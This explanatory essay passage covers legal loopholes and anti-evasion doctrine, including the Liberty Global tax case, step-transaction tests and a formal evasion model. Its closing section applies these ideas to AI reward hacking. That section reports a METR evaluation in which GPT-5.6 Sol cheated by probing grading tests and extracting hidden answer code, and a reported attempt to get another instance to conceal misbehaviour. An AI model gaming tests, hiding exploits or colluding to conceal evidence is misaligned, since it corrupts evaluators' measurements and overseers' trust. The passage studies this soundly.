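| Tenth Circuit majority | When a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress didn't intend |
| Eid, dissenting | When the provision depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive |
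| Tax Court in *Patel* | When earlier cases on the provision at issue show that courts applied the doctrine to it |

Liberty Global asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear the case. On 17 August 2026 the judges refused by nine votes to three, as Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026) reported. Judge Eid dissented from the order in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America*, arguing that the majority's standard leaves too much to courts and the government and that *Patel* supported a separate threshold.

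The decision binds only courts within the Tenth Circuit, and Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* criticizes the majority for giving no clear framework for deciding when the doctrine is relevant. The Tax Court generally follows the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's case. Mondaq's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand On Economic Substance* concludes that the Tax Court could therefore apply different tests to different taxpayers. Two companies might then carry out the same transaction and get different results because they are based in different states, which a principle of equal treatment for equal substance should prevent.

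So far, the disagreement has affected the reasoning more than the outcomes. The surgeon lost even though the Tax Court required a separate threshold. Curtis Kadau, the owner of a metal-coating business with a similar insurance arrangement, also lost and must pay a penalty of 40 percent of his unpaid tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026). The blog post *More on the Economic Substance Doctrine (ESD) and Relevancy in § 7701(o)* (2026) calls that result unsurprising on the facts. In *Liberty Global*, by contrast, the company had conceded everything else, so the government's economic substance argument would have failed under Eid's standard.

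### When several steps count as one

American courts can also merge the steps of a scheme and tax the result as a single transaction. They use three tests for this *step-transaction doctrine*:

- **Binding commitment:** when the taxpayer took the earlier step, they were already bound to take the later one.
- **End result:** the taxpayer planned the steps from the start as parts of one transaction with a particular result.
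- **Mutual interdependence:** the earlier step would have been pointless without the later one.

The tests can give different answers for hauliers who do much the same thing.

| What the haulier does | Binding commitment? | End result? | Interdependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a contract to deliver 150 kg of grain, then brings it in two trips | yes | yes | no |
| Plans without a contract to bring 150 kg of grain to market in two trips | no | yes | no |
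| Plans without a contract to bring in a 150 kg wine press in two halves | no | yes | yes |
| Brings 75 kg of grain, then gets an unexpected order for 75 kg more | no | no | no |

Suppose a haulier splits a load across two trips to avoid a legal limit on loads. Under the interdependence test, a court would treat the trips as one if each carried half a wine press, because half a press is useless alone, but it could treat two trips carrying grain as separate. The binding-commitment test would let the owner of the press avoid the limit if no contract required the second trip, so hauliers would soon learn not to sign such contracts. The end-result test is harder to plan around because it combines steps that were planned from the start to reach a particular result.

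Merging also gives a different result from the economic substance test for the haulier with the small cart. He planned both trips, so under the end-result test he has moved 150 kg and owes the fee. That seems fair if the town wants everyone who moves heavy goods to pay, and nobody has to accuse him of exploiting a loophole.

Katz and Sandroni's legal routes, which reach a forbidden result through permitted steps, are an obvious target for the doctrine. A court that merges the steps compares the beginning of the route directly with its end. But someone can follow such a route without having planned it. A man who kills a robber only after the robber turns violent does something that would have been illegal at the start. The end-result test would not merge his steps unless he had planned to provoke the violence.

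In *Liberty Global*, the government also made an alternative argument based on the step-transaction doctrine, but neither court decided it. The company admitted that it would probably not have taken steps 1 to 3 if it had not been contemplating the sale, which comes close to mutual interdependence.

### What a scheme is worth before the ruling

A taxpayer has to act before a court decides which description applies. Suppose a scheme loses 1 before tax, mostly in fees, and saves 21 in tax. If it succeeds, the taxpayer gains 20. If the authorities disallow it, the saving disappears and the taxpayer pays a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 4.2, for a total loss of 5.2. If p is the probability of disallowance, the expected gain is

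$$20(1-p) - 5.2p = 20 - 25.2p$$

This is positive if p is below 20/25.2, or about 0.79. A taxpayer who cares only about the average result would therefore go ahead with a scheme that has a 75 percent chance of failing.

More generally, if a scheme costs c, saves S and carries a penalty at rate f, it pays when

$$p < \frac{1 - c/S}{1 + f}$$

At a penalty rate of 40 percent, the limit in the example drops from 0.79 to 0.68. It does not drop further because disallowance mostly takes back a saving the taxpayer would not have had without the scheme.

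The value of p depends on both the chance that the authorities examine the return and the chance that they then win. If they examine half of all such returns and win every case, p is 0.5 and the scheme is still worth 7.4 on average. The penalty would have to exceed 90 percent of the unpaid tax to make the scheme unprofitable.

The actual penalty for transactions without economic substance is 20 or 40 percent, and liability is strict, so honest belief in the scheme is no defence. To get the lower rate, the taxpayer must adequately disclose the transaction when filing the return, according to the National Law Review. Disclosure may also attract an examination. In the example, it reduces the cost of disallowance, measured against success, from 29.4 to 25.2. Disclosing is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability of disallowance by less than a sixth of its value, for instance from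 0.30 to below 0.35.

When the taxpayer chooses, then, "permitted" is a probability. What the taxpayer does is clear, and only a court's classification of it is uncertain.

Liberty Global's executives knew about this kind of risk. While they were planning Project Soy, the press reported that the Treasury meant to close the gap, and advisers warned them that a regulation issued by the end of June 2019 could apply from 1 January 2018. The Treasury issued one in time, and the company followed it in its first return, but then filed an amended return, arguing that the regulation was invalid. The trial judge agreed that it was invalid, because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation, but then ruled against the company on economic substance.

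### Was a reclassified act ever a loophole?

If a court decides that the haulier's two trips were really one heavy load, it is not obvious whether he used a loophole or failed to pay a fee he owed.

On the traditional legal view, a judgment states what the law already was, so the two trips were never in L, and neither was Evelyn Gregory's reorganization. But this view makes every loophole successful by definition, because any scheme that loses in court was never one. It also means a person can't know whether he is using a loophole until the case is over.

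The alternative is to keep L tied to the words of the particular rule. Project Soy then remains in L but not in P, and the court denied its benefits on a separate ground. The judges seem to have thought of it this way, since both the majority and the dissent called the mismatch a loophole. The majority also cited decades of precedent for disregarding transactions that comply with the code's literal terms.

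Eid's theory combines the two answers. If the doctrine is only a way of interpreting economic terms, an act that fails the test never satisfied the provision, so it wasn't a loophole. In her view, Project Soy did satisfy the provisions, so it was a loophole that only Congress could properly close.

A description of the two trips is clearer if it names the map it uses, because they are a loophole under d and an ordinary failure to pay under d′. The haulier made the trips without knowing which map the court would apply, and he took the risk that it would keep d. He therefore tried to exploit the rule, whatever the court later decides, though only the court's map matters for the town's accounts.

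### The Anti-Evasion Proposition

Courts could try to stop such schemes by looking at how a person came to have their options. Katz and Sandroni use a two-period model to show what a complete solution would involve. In period 0, a person chooses a menu M from a collection W of available menus. In period 1, they choose an option from M. The *extended law* C* determines which options on each menu are legal, and this can depend on the other menus in W.

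An extended law *cannot be evaded* if choosing a different menu never makes an illegal option legal. That is, for any menus M and N in W and any option a on both,

$$a \in C^*(M) \iff a \in C^*(N)$$

A law is *strict* if a function f labels each option 1 or 0 such that, on every menu that contains the option, it is legal if its label is 1 and illegal if its label is 0. By the Anti-Evasion Proposition, an extended law is impossible to evade if and only if it is strict.

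To prove this, suppose a law cannot be evaded, and label an option 1 if it is legal on at least one menu in W and 0 otherwise. An option labeled 1 must be legal on every menu in W that contains it, since otherwise a person could make it legal by switching to a menu where it is legal. An option labeled 0 is illegal on every menu in W that contains it, so the law is strict. Conversely, a strict law gives each option a fixed label, so choosing another menu can't change its status.

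For example, suppose a man who expects an attack can wait for it in a yard with a gate or in one without.

| Yard | His options | Legal under ordinary self-defence | Legal under a law that cannot be evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a gate | kill, die, escape | die, escape | die, escape |
| Without a gate | kill, die | kill, die | die |

Under ordinary self-defence law, a man who wants to kill lawfully will choose a yard with no gate, so that he cannot retreat. To stop him, the law must also forbid killing there, even though he will die if he obeys.

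The condition is stricter than the one in the Manipulation Theorem, which only required the law to follow a ranking. In the town that orders people to burn whichever available fuel gives off the least smoke, a resident who has both charcoal and wood must burn the charcoal. If he never buys charcoal, he may burn wood. This was not manipulation by contraction, because he removed the only legal option. The two-period model counts it as evasion, so a law that follows a ranking can still fail the stricter condition.

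The proof does little more than unpack the definition, so the result depends on whether the definition describes evasion well. The definition counts any change in an option's status as an opportunity for evasion, even if the person chose the menu for an innocent reason. It treats a man who waits in the yard without a gate because his children are there the same as one who waits there hoping to kill.

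The definition also applies to one collection W at a time. A law could forbid killing by the man who had a choice of yards but allow it by a man who was locked in the yard without a gate. People who never had a choice could then still claim self-defence. But as courts consider earlier choices, fewer people qualify, because almost anyone could have avoided an attack by staying at home that day.

Courts have to keep looking further back because people respond to each anti-evasion rule by making the manoeuvre earlier, as with the man who hid his manuscript. Katz and Sandroni also give an example from employment, where a business can sometimes avoid liability for a worker by making its connection to him indirect enough.

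If the law excuses a forced choice, a person can arrange for others to force that choice on him. Preventing this completely would mean giving up the defences of necessity and duress as well as self-defence. Katz and Sandroni add that it would even mean punishing people for things they could not control.

### Why an incomplete rule can still be useful

A rule can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every manoeuvre. Katz and Sandroni accept that anti-evasion rules can reduce manipulation, and the haulier's case shows one way this can happen, because acting earlier or more slowly usually costs more.

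Suppose again that one heavy trip costs the haulier 14 with the fee and two light ones cost 8. The town now charges by the total weight each haulier moves in a day, so he can avoid the fee only by making the light trips on separate days and storing half the goods overnight. If storage costs 3, he pays 11 in all and still splits the load. If it costs 7, splitting would cost 15, so he makes one heavy trip and pays the fee. The rule deters only hauliers whose storage costs more than 6.

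The rule also charges some hauliers who aren't splitting loads to avoid the fee. A haulier who carries 75 kg for each of two unrelated customers on the same day now owes it, though neither consignment is heavy. If the town adds up weights over a week, it will stop more splitting but charge more hauliers like him. To choose the period that best balances these effects, the town needs estimates of how many hauliers of each kind there are, but it doesn't need a complete ranking of every possible act.

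Time makes evasion harder in other ways too. A debtor who has to give assets to favoured creditors two years before bankruptcy must act before he knows whether he will go bankrupt. The Anti-Evasion Proposition leaves out such difficulties because it treats every menu in W as equally easy to choose.

### Rescoring an AI system's results

The standard definitions of reward hacking don't allow an act to be reclassified afterwards. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable pairs and Laidlaw and colleagues' definition based on correlated proxies both assume two fixed reward functions. An agent that earns 10 points from an exploit in training keeps them, even if the designers later decide that the exploit shouldn't have counted.

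Designers can include later review in the proxy if they decide on it beforehand. Suppose an honest solution earns 6 points and an exploit earns 10, or 0 if a reviewer catches it. Training on the reviewed scores will favour the exploit if the chance of being caught is below 0.4. This is the taxpayer's calculation with expected points in place of expected money. The definitions apply to the reviewed score, since it is another proxy reward, but not to a decision that designers make only after seeing what the agent did.

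Such decisions can greatly affect how capable a system appears. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

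The result depended on how METR classified these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

An example shows how the same runs can support such different results. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats successfully on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. If the evaluators leave out the four cheating runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50 percent. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 percent, so it depends on how the evaluators count the cheating runs.

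METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Its standard rule in effect assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, which probably underestimates the model's ability. Excluding the runs in which it cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The Tenth Circuit had an easier job when it disregarded steps 1 to 3 of Project Soy, because it still had a real sale to tax. METR had no honest attempts to substitute for the runs in which the model cheated. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

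As in tax law, the general rule existed before the conduct. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR normally counts runs that break the rules or use loopholes as failures. METR had to decide afterwards which runs the rule covered. The rule groups together conduct that lawyers would separate, since using a strategy the task disallows resembles evasion, while exploiting a bug nobody mentioned may be closer to avoidance. METR also thinks the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

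If the results of later review feed back into training, a trained system has the same incentive as a taxpayer to avoid detection. Detected exploits lose their reward and undetected ones keep it, so training may favour exploits that are harder to detect. METR worries about this because OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.
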